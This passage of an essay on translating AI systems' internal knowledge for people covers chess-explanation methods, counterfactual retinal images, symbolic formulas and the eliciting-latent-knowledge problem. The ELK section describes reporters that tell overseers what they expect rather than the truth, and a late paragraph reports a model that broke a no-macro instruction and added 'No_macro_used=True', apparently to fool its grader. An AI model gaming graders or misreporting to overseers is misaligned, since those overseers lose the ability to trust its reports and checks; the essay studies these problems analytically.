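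BinProp, the method that Press and Golubev propose, first builds a general collection of motifs. A language model writes a motif, and a program runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, being ahead in material is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its gap is more than one percentage point and it doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The model gets feedback and tries again, 100 times in all. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks up to three motifs from the collection that fit the eight example positions and have large gaps.

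With BinProp, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested. The other seven scored between 4.9% and 17.3% when asked directly, and between 17.4% and 29.1% with BinProp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the least, from 17.3% to 21.4%, which could be due to chance. The method also raised every model's average in Go and shogi. In draughts it helped seven models, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

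These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for each of the 24 positions would score about 35% on average, because the worst of the three groups would usually have about three right answers out of eight. A motif can do worse than a coin because it tends to give the same answer for positions that look alike, and it scores zero if that answer is wrong for a whole group. Some motifs are therefore very good even though the averages are low. If someone who knew the test answers picked the best motif for each position from all eight models' selections, the average would be 66%. Finding the right motif for a given move seems to be at least as hard as writing good ones.

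Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from random sets of ten motifs and had each evaluator choose between continuations of a good move and a weaker one. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66).

Press and Golubev also adapted the method of Cui and colleagues to their test by having Fable 5 write plans and converting the claims in them into motifs. The motifs scored only 2.4%. This doesn't make the plans bad, because a plan is meant to tell a player what to do in one position, while a motif has to recognise an advantage in many. But it shows that the judgement of an explanation depends heavily on which behaviour the test measures. Press and Golubev did not test whether players choose better moves after reading BinProp's explanations.

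Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations, one from BinProp and one from the same model without it, and chose which better explained why one position was better for White or Black. Their choices measure only how plausible the explanations seemed. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. Since the interval includes 50%, the result is also compatible with no preference. Two players who saw the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On the pairs where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time, but the interval, from 48.4% to 94.7%, again includes 50%.

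A motif that combines several ideas can also score well. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One is True if the player's own pieces are safe and the player has a concrete target (a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an exposed king). Such a motif covers many positions because it can be True for unrelated reasons. Most of Opus 5's motifs contain one idea each. They seem to be better explanations than Fable 5's, but the two models' scores are close, with Opus 5 slightly lower at 29.1%. To make a motif easier to use, another program records the facts that made it True in a given position, such as which pieces attack squares near the king, and a language model turns them into readable English.

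### A chess network that writes

With both methods, the engine plays and something else explains. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), presents QUEEN, a system that both plays and explains. It joins a chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, through extra layers that let the language model draw on Leela's activations while it writes. QUEEN therefore uses the internals of its source system, but its training rewards correct statements about the board and good moves, not true accounts of why Leela rates a move highly.

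The researchers first trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which piece is on a square or what a bishop would attack after three more moves. They then taught QUEEN to write explanations by training it on about 8,400 examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. Each explanation discusses the position, then names a best move and the line of play expected to follow.

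QUEEN then improved by learning from its own analysis. For each training position, it suggested three promising moves and explained the position each would lead to. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three texts into one explanation of the original position. If the merged explanation recommended better play than QUEEN's original one, according to Stockfish's evaluation, it became a new training example. The aim is for QUEEN to learn to reach immediately a conclusion that previously required looking one move further ahead.

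Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one drop. On the same scale, the median grandmaster is rated 2730 and GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071. Each estimate is based on only 32 games, but the gap between QUEEN and Sol is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear whether QUEEN's written discussion affects which move it chooses. QUEEN writes the discussion before it names the best move, so the discussion could influence the choice. But in its later training examples, a program picks the move before the explanation is written, by comparing QUEEN's numerical evaluations of the three positions. Qwen3.8-27B must then write an explanation that concludes in favour of this move, even if the text about another move sounds more favourable.

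Its results support this. QUEEN outplays Sol by more than 600 rating points, but a language-model judge rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for Sol. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. In nearly a quarter of the puzzles, then, it supported a sound move with a flawed line. Later moves are harder to predict, so some of these errors are expected. But if the written analysis determined the choice of move, one would expect weaker analysis to lead to weaker moves.

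Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN copies Leela's top move and adds an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against copying, but QUEEN could still make its own choice from Leela's activations and add the explanation afterwards. To settle the question, an experimenter could reverse the verdict on a move in QUEEN's text, have QUEEN continue from there, and see whether its final choice changes.

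Experiments with other systems suggest that, even within one text, some of a model's written reasoning can influence its choice while the rest mostly accompanies it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing a version of four-in-a-row. The models wrote out lines several moves deep before choosing. Yet for every model analysed, a formula that used only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that used the whole written analysis. The results of deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the choice depended mainly on what the models wrote about the immediate moves.

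Training can affect whether a model's stated reasoning matches its decisions. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught one version of a language model to name the best move and another to write out the best line of play. After reinforcement learning, both played about equally well, but the first often gave reasoning that did not match its move, while the second's reasoning mostly did. This is encouraging for QUEEN, which also learns from lines of play. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, though, because a text written to justify a decision can agree with it perfectly.

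### When the system's own reasons matter

Press and Golubev's score measures only how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones. They say explicitly that it does not show whether the motif matches the engine's internal reasoning.

If a motif reliably marks positions that are good for White, someone who wants to play better chess can use it even if Stockfish computes nothing like it, because the pattern is a fact about chess. Likewise, a student can learn from a sound line in one of QUEEN's explanations whether or not that line determined QUEEN's choice. For these readers, behavioural fidelity is a sufficient aim, provided the tests include positions that the explanation was not written for.

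It matters more to someone who wants to repair the engine. Suppose Stockfish overrates a certain type of endgame, and a motif about active rooks matches its evaluations there. The developers might adjust how the program evaluates rooks and find that nothing improves, because the error came from the search stopping too early. They would have to intervene on the program itself to find out which explanation is right.

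The engine's reasons also matter to someone looking for a machine-unique concept. Press and Golubev applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that are present some moves after it but not after three alternatives that another Go program, KataGo, ranked highly. A Go player may find these motifs useful, but language models trained on human writing had proposed them, and they were already in the collection. If AlphaGo had an idea that people lacked, BinProp could have missed it and still found these three familiar differences between the positions. Looking for such an idea requires something closer to AlphaZero's concept vectors.

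BinProp can still go beyond textbook ideas. One of Opus 5's motifs compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Few players would think of counting that, but anyone can understand it. It is a new description of an advantage, found without opening an engine, so it remains unknown whether any engine uses it.

There is also evidence that a system's outputs leave out useful information. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a language model to work with a Leela network on tasks such as commentary and judging how interesting a puzzle is. Both could read a text summary of the engine's best moves and evaluations. The version that also received the engine's activations did better on every task, and the gap widened during training. Harini and colleagues call the loss "verbalization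 debt". The text was a standard list of moves and numbers, so a better description might have closed part of the gap. The reader was also a language model, which can use thousands of numbers that a person cannot.

Chess is a favourable case because a reader can test any advice within a few games. A doctor cannot do the same with a system that predicts which patients will get worse, so a behavioural explanation could mislead the doctor, just as the temperature rule misled the gardener.

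## The case for pictures, simulations and formulas

Some findings are hard to put into words because nobody yet knows which features to describe. Ophthalmologists examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease, but they knew of no feature that distinguished men's retinas from women's. Given a photograph of each, a neural network that Poplin and colleagues trained in 2018 would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time. Without words for the difference, an AI translator could alter a photograph until the network's classification changes, then let people compare the two versions.

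### Altering an eye

An older kind of picture, the heat map, colours the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a network's answer. For Poplin's network, these were usually the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. An ophthalmologist can see from the map that the vessels contributed, but not which feature of them mattered, such as their thickness, straightness or number.

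*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) goes further with StylEx, a method that edits the image. The researchers first train a classifier, such as one that predicts sex. They then train a second network, the generator, to redraw photographs from a list of numbers. Its training rewards copies that resemble the originals and get the same output from the classifier, so the generator has to preserve even faint details that the classifier uses. Next, a program raises and lowers each number in turn and records how much the classifier's output changes. For each of the numbers with the largest effects, it produces pairs of images that differ only in that number. These counterfactual images show how a photograph would have to differ to change the classifier's output. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists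 examines the pairs and suggests what has changed and why it might matter.

For sex, one of these changes made the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible in images that the classifier rated as more male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected a peculiarity of the dataset, perhaps a difference in short-sightedness or pigmentation between its men and women, and called for further investigation.

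The method also exposed a shortcut in a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, presumably because the condition is common among women of reproductive age, who also wear more eyeliner. A heat map would have highlighted the eyelid and might have led doctors to look for a medical reason. In another classifier, paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar. Paler margins could be a new sign of diabetes, which often occurs with damage to glands in the eyelid, but this has not been confirmed.

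Lang and colleagues also found changes that experts could see in an animation but could not describe or explain. In those cases, the animation gave them nothing they could check.

### Fourteen guesses about the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, turned pictures into measurable claims. They adjusted a photograph, without a separate generator, to strengthen the "male" or "female" output of their own classifier. The male versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and the optic disc became sharper. The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these images and some heat maps, including one that men's vessels have more branches.

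They tested all 14 on 100 photographs that the network had never processed, and nine held up. Five of those nine also held up on another 400. The table shows these five and one that failed. The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, in standard deviations.

| Difference in men's eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 |
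| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc (not confirmed) | 0.71 | 0.12 |

All the effects shrank, as expected after picking the most promising results from a small sample. The pictures had consistently shown a more prominent optic disc in men, but none of the three measurements of the disc (size, brightness and sharpness) passed both rounds. Without the second round, some of these differences would have been published as discoveries.

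The five confirmed differences are real features of eyes, but they do not show that the network uses them, because nobody added or removed vessel branches to see whether its output changed. StylEx's edits do change the classifier's output, but Lang and colleagues did not measure the new signs in fresh photographs. A convincing study would edit the signs to see whether the output changes and also measure them in fresh photographs.

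Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs and asked which eye in each pair was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They then watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. After about 15 minutes of this training, they scored 65.9%. Another 31 people, who had no experience of retinal photographs, improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks. That skill seemed to take years to learn, but novices did as well as professionals once researchers had explained one distinguishing feature to them, so the hard part may be finding the feature.

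This is some of the best evidence that people can learn something from a network that experts did not know. But the study had no group that took the test twice without training, and no group that practised with feedback but wasn't told about the five differences. The lack of the second group matters because the differences are so small. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who could count the junctions and endpoints exactly would pick the man's eye about 58% of the time. Someone who used all five signs would be right about 65% of the time if the signs were independent, but they overlap heavily, since vessels with more branches also have more junctions. The trained participants did slightly better than 65%. They may have picked up other cues during practice, or the test pairs may have shown the signs more clearly than the 400 photographs did.

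The training used words as well as pictures. The altered images helped the researchers think of hypotheses, but the participants learned from a presentation that described what to look for, such as a brighter area around the disc in women. So the study is stronger evidence that pictures help researchers find a description than that pictures can replace one.

Much of what networks can detect remains untranslated. Delavari and colleagues had only a small dataset, and their network would rank a pair correctly 66 to 73% of the time, compared with 97% for Poplin's. People could also find differences without altered images. An earlier study that Delavari and colleagues cite compared about 40 measurements chosen from clinical knowledge. A combination of those that differed classified 77.9% of eyes correctly, though testing so many measurements on the same data risks false positives. *Association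 between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

A follow-up on patients with diabetic eye disease has reached only the first stage. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) found that heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may develop differently in women and men, but the maps do not show which features the network used.

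### Realistic images and unwanted changes

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, applied one to diabetic retinopathy, a disease whose signs ophthalmologists know well. At each step, the diffusion model pulls the image towards a realistic retina, a classifier pulls it towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a penalty pulls it back towards the original photograph. Ten specialists shown sets of three images identified the artificial one 36.3% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. In a second test, ophthalmologists judged the disease correctly in 81% of real photographs and 78% of altered ones.

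Setting the strength of the penalty requires a compromise. With a strong penalty, the method left traces of disease in eyes it was supposed to make healthy. With a weak one, it removed those traces but also redrew some of the blood vessels. If the disease were unknown, a viewer could not tell which of these changes mattered.

The images also depend on more than the original classifier. Used alone, that classifier hardly changed the images of healthy eyes, so the researchers combined it with a second one they had trained to resist misleading changes to an image. The second classifier produced clearer signs of disease but was less accurate. The pictures therefore partly reflect what the second classifier responds to and what the diffusion model has learned about retinas.

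*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes a similar objection to generators in general: a changed image may reflect the classifier, the generator's model of a normal image, or an accident of the search. It proposes dropping the generator and building the change from evidence that the classifier itself uses. This should suit someone auditing the classifier, who needs an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it looks less natural.

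*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does not use a classifier. It compares a collection of images from healthy people with one from patients, separates the features that vary in both from those particular to one, and swaps only the latter. The resulting pictures cannot explain a classifier, but they avoid its mistakes, which helps someone who wants to learn about the disease. They would not avoid a confounder in the data, though. If patients with low haemoglobin wear more eyeliner, the comparison could still pick out eyeliner.

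When an edit changes several things at once, researchers can sometimes measure how much each contributes. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. One of their classifiers predicts a genetic feature of bowel tumours from stained tissue. Their altered images changed both the tissue and the colour of the stain, and staining differs between hospitals. So they made two hybrids from each original image and its altered version, one with the original tissue in the new colours and one with the new tissue in the original colours.

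Suppose the classifier's score is 0 for the original image, 2 when only the colour changes, 7 when only the tissue changes and 10 when both change. Changing the colour first adds 2 and changing it last adds 3, so its average contribution is 2.5. The tissue contributes the other 7.5. In the real images, shifting towards the genetic feature raised the score by a median of 8.9. The median contribution was about 7.4 from the tissue and about 1.1 from the colour (medians don't necessarily add up to the total).

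That answers the worry about staining, but "tissue" still covers several changes. Pathologists who examined the images noted lost gland structure, more solid growth and more mucus, and a separate count showed more immune cells. All of these changes were already known to accompany the genetic feature, and the classifier was only moderately accurate, so Žigutytė and colleagues treat the case as an audit of the classifier, not a discovery about tumours.

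### Fitting a formula to part of a network

A law of motion is more useful to a physicist as an equation than as a picture. In symbolic distillation, researchers train a network on data and then search for short formulas that reproduce what parts of the network compute. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) tested the idea on simulated particles with known forces between them. It used a graph network, in which one part computes a "message" for each pair of particles and another part uses the messages to predict each particle's acceleration. After training, the messages encoded the forces, and formulas fitted to the messages could recover the force laws.

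*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) builds on PySR, a program that fits formulas by search. PySR changes and recombines formulas over many generations and keeps the most accurate one at each level of complexity. The network makes this search much easier by dividing the problem. Suppose a law consists of one formula for the force and another for how a particle responds to the sum of the forces, with 1,000 candidates for each. A direct search of the data would have to test a million combinations, but with a separate part of the network for each formula, the program can search for each one separately and test only 2,000 candidates.

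*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) applied the method to 30 years of data on the motions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The network learned to simulate these motions, and the researchers also inferred the masses of the bodies. The formula they then fitted to the learned force was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

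As an invented example of the last step, suppose the message part of a network gives the forces in the second column for two bodies of fixed mass.

| Distance *r* | Network | 12/*r* | 12/*r*² | 12.1/*r*^2.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.10 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.10 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The first formula is clearly wrong. The other two fit well, the last slightly better. They are also equally complex, since PySR counts the numbers, variables and operations in a formula, and each has five. A physicist would still choose 12/*r*², because Newton's law has an exponent of exactly 2. For a new finding, there is no such law, and the best way to choose between the formulas is to test them far from the original data. At a distance of 30, these two differ by about 9%.

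The method has also produced a new equation. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review of the field, the researchers behind the 2020 work applied the method to a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of the mass in the universe. They found a formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is at a given place from the masses of nearby structures. Tan and colleagues report that it outperformed models designed by hand. The formula expresses a machine-found regularity in a form that scientists can use, but it is empirical, so it predicts the concentration without explaining it. It also describes a simulation whose rules researchers had written.

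### What a formula leaves out

These successes depended on networks with a suitable structure. A graph network has a separate part for the effect of one body on another, so researchers know where to look for a force. Tan and colleagues contrast this with work by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers on planetary motion. The transformers predicted orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions differed from one sample to another, and none matched Newton's law. A network that predicts accurately may therefore not contain a short law to extract.

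Even a correct formula may be hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues tested SymTorch, their open-source software, on the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions trace a shape with two lobes and are very sensitive to the starting point. They hid the three variables in data with many more dimensions, and trained a network to compress the data and learn the motion. The formulas they fitted differed from Lorenz's, partly because the network had learned different variables, but after a change of variables their solutions traced the same two lobes. As a simpler example, the equation of a circle, *x*² + *y*² = 1, becomes *u*² − 2*uv* + 2*v*² = 1 when rewritten with *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *y*, and few people would recognise it.

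The formulas predicted the motion on 200 new trajectories better than the network they came from. The network had apparently overfitted to the one trajectory in its training data, so formulas that matched it more closely would have described the system less accurately.

SymTorch can also replace part of a network with the formula that describes it, then run the whole network to see what changes, which is a useful check on the formula. Tan and colleagues have applied this to language models, replacing up to seven layer components with formulas, mainly to gain speed. The formulas took compressed combinations of activations as inputs, and these combinations have no names. A formula for gravity is readable because people already know what mass and distance are. A short formula in unnamed variables may be no easier to understand than the network, so a machine-unique concept would need its variables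 translated first.

### Letting people try things out

A simulation lets people choose which change to test, whereas a counterfactual image shows them only one. The gardener drew the wrong conclusion from the 200-day greenhouse log because nearly all the warm days were also bright. With sliders for light and temperature connected to the network, the gardener could set up a bright, freezing day and watch the vents open, then move the temperature slider and see that nothing changed. This would correct the mistake in a few minutes.

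The sliders would work so well because there are only two inputs. With 20 inputs that could each be on or off, there would be more than a million settings, and people would mostly try those that already seemed sensible to them. The sliders also don't show why the network behaves as it does. A network that ignores temperature and one that computes an effect of temperature and later cancels it out would look identical to the gardener. An engineer who removed the cancelling step, thinking it useless, would discover only afterwards that the output now depended on temperature.

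An AI agent that writes software could build such a panel for a particular reader and add new controls on request. If the agent writes an imitation of the source system instead of connecting the panel to it, the imitation may contain errors. For example, if the agent wrongly programs a simulated greenhouse to open its vents above 25 degrees, the gardener's experiments will only confirm the mistake. An imitation therefore needs checking against the original, including on unlikely settings such as a bright, freezing day.

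More ambitious proposals would put people inside the display. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) describes designs for extended reality, which includes virtual reality and glasses that add images to the wearer's surroundings. In one design, an emergency doctor sees a holographic tree of possible decisions. Bands show the uncertainty, and labels distinguish the AI system's forecasts from the judgement of the doctor in charge. The doctor could compare the branches before deciding.

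A display like this might suit reasoning that is too large to explain in prose. Some of the chess trees that Cui and colleagues built became too big for a language model to read, but a person could follow one branch at a time. The tree would still show only what the system predicts after each decision, not why. *Self++* is a design blueprint, not an experiment, so it offers no evidence that doctors would understand such a system better.

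Piumsomboon also warns that extended reality can persuade people without their noticing, since it shapes what they perceive as well as what they do. Under the blueprint, designers should therefore show uncertainty and let users challenge or override the system. These protections are sensible, but a vivid tree built on a wrong forecast may give a doctor no reason to challenge it. A fair trial would show the same forecasts to one group of doctors as a hologram and to another as a plain table, then ask both groups to predict what the system would forecast for new patients.

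## The case that a readable translation need not be an explanation

Most people who build translators would agree that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such explanations may give users unwarranted confidence. The sceptics go further and argue that the usual training methods don't reward a translator for describing the machine truthfully, and that the training score can't reveal when a description is false.

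### The diamond and the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many locks and machines. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to pick plans whose videos they would approve of.

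Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might replace it with a copy or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would look the same. But the predictor could hardly forecast the false picture without representing, somewhere in its activations, that something had happened to the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts honestly when the people asking cannot see them.

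The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. Researchers would train it on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

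| What happens | Stage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes near the diamond | Training | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Training | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a photograph, but its edge shows | Training | No | No |
| The system swaps the diamond for a perfect copy | Use | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so the researchers cannot tell from the score which one they have. If people mislabel some videos, the human simulator even scores higher. With three mislabelled videos in 1,000, for example, the human simulator makes the same three mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 997.

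Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. People supply the labels, so every training example is a case in which a person can tell what happened. The two reporters disagree only where the predictor represents something a person would miss, and nobody can reliably label those cases.

Researchers could stage some deceptions themselves by having one person secretly tamper with the camera and then provide the correct answer. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideally careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on unknown physics, such as corrupting computer memory through an undiscovered property of transistors.

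Another idea is to favour simple reporters, since the direct translator only has to look up the answer while the human simulator has to imitate a person's reasoning. But the human simulator's task doesn't grow as the predictor becomes more advanced, while direct translation may get harder as the predictor's terms move away from human ones. For example, a diamond is easy to find in a list of objects but much harder to find in a description of every atom in the building. At some point, imitating a person becomes simpler than translating directly. This is a problem for translating machine-unique concepts, which may be far from any human terms.

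The Alignment Research Center, which published Christiano and colleagues' work, later held a contest for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that produce identical videos, though the diamond is safe in one world and a thief has taken it in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. That would rule out the pure human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by letting some irrelevant detail of the hidden state affect its answers.

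Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one possible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that a human simulator could arise, not that it usually would. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a related theorem, that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those three measurements, but they have no record of sunshine. Even if all their feedback is correct, the system may learn to give answers about the sun that its evaluators would accept instead of its own best guess.

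The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It does not rule out a method that works 99 times out of 100, or one that examines the system's internal state. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the quality of the evaluator during training, makes the model's answers depend on that quality, and then requests answers fit for an ideal evaluator. This could work only if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator available, which Christiano and colleagues doubt.

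The same problem could affect the talking version of AlphaZero that Kim and colleagues imagine. Suppose grandmasters rate its explanations and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The program could earn good ratings by describing what makes AlphaZero prefer a move, or by giving whatever reason a grandmaster would find convincing. For ordinary moves, both approaches may give the same reason. For a move that depends on an idea people lack, the second approach would explain the move with ideas they already have, and the grandmasters might well prefer that explanation.

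### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Natural language autoencoders seem to avoid this trap. In their main stage of training, the score compares activations with reconstructions, so no human judgement is available to imitate. (The warm start is less innocent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt for Claude's summaries "deliberately leads the witness" by asking what a language model must be thinking.)

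Šekrst and Geld argue that passing the reconstruction test does not establish that a text explains anything. In their view, recovering an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still misdescribe what the activation does.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the score depends only on how accurate the reconstruction is. The second needs an example. Suppose a language model enters a particular state whenever it reaches the end of a recipe's ingredient list, and this state causes it to start a numbered list of instructions. Here are three labels for the state, with invented scores.

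| Label | Reconstruction score | Expected result of suppressing the state |
|---|---|---|
| "End of an ingredient list" | 0.70 | No prediction |
| "End of an ingredient list; about to number the steps" | 0.70 | The numbered steps disappear |
| "End of an ingredient list; estimating the cooking time" | 0.70 | The cooking time disappears or changes |

All three labels identify the state. The third is false, but the reconstructor can recover the activation from the words "end of an ingredient list" alone. If an experimenter suppressed the state, the numbered steps would disappear but the cooking time would remain, so the intervention test would show that the third label is false. Šekrst and Geld distinguish the identifying clause, which picks out the state, from the characterising clause, which describes its role.

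In practice, a characterising clause will usually affect the reconstruction at least slightly. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score depends on where the words move the reconstruction, not on whether they are true. "Estimating the cooking time" hurts the score only slightly because its words belong in a recipe. "Working out a tax bill" would probably hurt it more, though it is no more false.

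Training may still favour the true clause for many states, because an activation that leads to numbered steps presumably contains some information about them. This may be why the descriptions are as useful as they are, but there is little direct evidence for it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements to see how much worse the reconstruction became, they used statements about the input text, not characterising clauses.

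A true description can fail to explain how a model reached its answer. In the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's intermediate representation stood for Texas. Someone could describe it as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each phrase, both would score the same, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

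Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes a similar argument using signalling games, in which a speaker sends a message and a listener acts on it. In NLA training, the listener has to rebuild one activation. Someone overseeing a model instead has to decide which of several rival accounts of the same activation is true. Training never presents rival accounts, so it never rewards a text for ruling them out. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes a worse possibility, in which the reconstructor could come to rely on false wording as a private code, so that correcting the text would lower the reconstruction score.

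Denamganaï also connects the argument to ELK by distinguishing claims about the input, such as whether the user asked about trademarks, from claims about what the activation encodes and claims about what the model is doing, including what it plans or intends. Anyone with the transcript can check the first kind, but checking the other two requires knowledge of the model's internal state, which the NLA was supposed to provide. So although the verbaliser doesn't learn from human judgements, its users still lack correct answers in the cases that interest them most.

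### Stated reasoning and introspection

Researchers faced a similar problem with chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Models answer more questions correctly when they write out their steps, and the steps look like reasoning, so people took them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Šekrst and Geld cite several experiments that cast doubt on this. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put a biased hint in the prompt, and models followed it without mentioning it. Here too, the score depends only on the final answer, not on whether the written steps describe how the model reached it.

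The other parallel is human introspection. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and rely on general beliefs about how people decide. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

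Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978) describe a patient whose two brain halves had been surgically separated. The half that controls speech saw a picture of a chicken claw, and the other half saw a snow scene. Asked to point to matching pictures, the patient picked a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow scene, but the speaking half had not seen that scene, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

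These cases show that a coherent report can be wrong about its cause, but they are weak evidence about NLAs. As Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, a verbaliser works differently, since it reads a stored activation after the event. The psychological evidence is also less negative than the famous examples suggest. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports about swapped choices drew on internal evidence as well as on the misleading feedback. In work on verbal reports that began in 1980, Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one had in mind during a task, which can provide reliable data, from explaining why one did something, which requires further inference.

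That distinction fits the NLA case studies fairly well. "Rabbit", "Russian" and "491" are things a model might have represented at the time, and the researchers found independent support for each. Claims about purpose are harder to support. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts in computer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA text, the model was thinking about a grader and treated the line as a trick to mislead the grader. The script makes that plausible, but a good reconstruction would show at most that the activation contained something about graders, not that the line was a trick. The follow-up experiment that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, with rewards for even numbers, used a different model.

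Johansson and colleagues could catch the false reports because they had a separate record of which face each participant had chosen. There is usually no such record for a claim about a model's purpose.

### Reading the text as testimony

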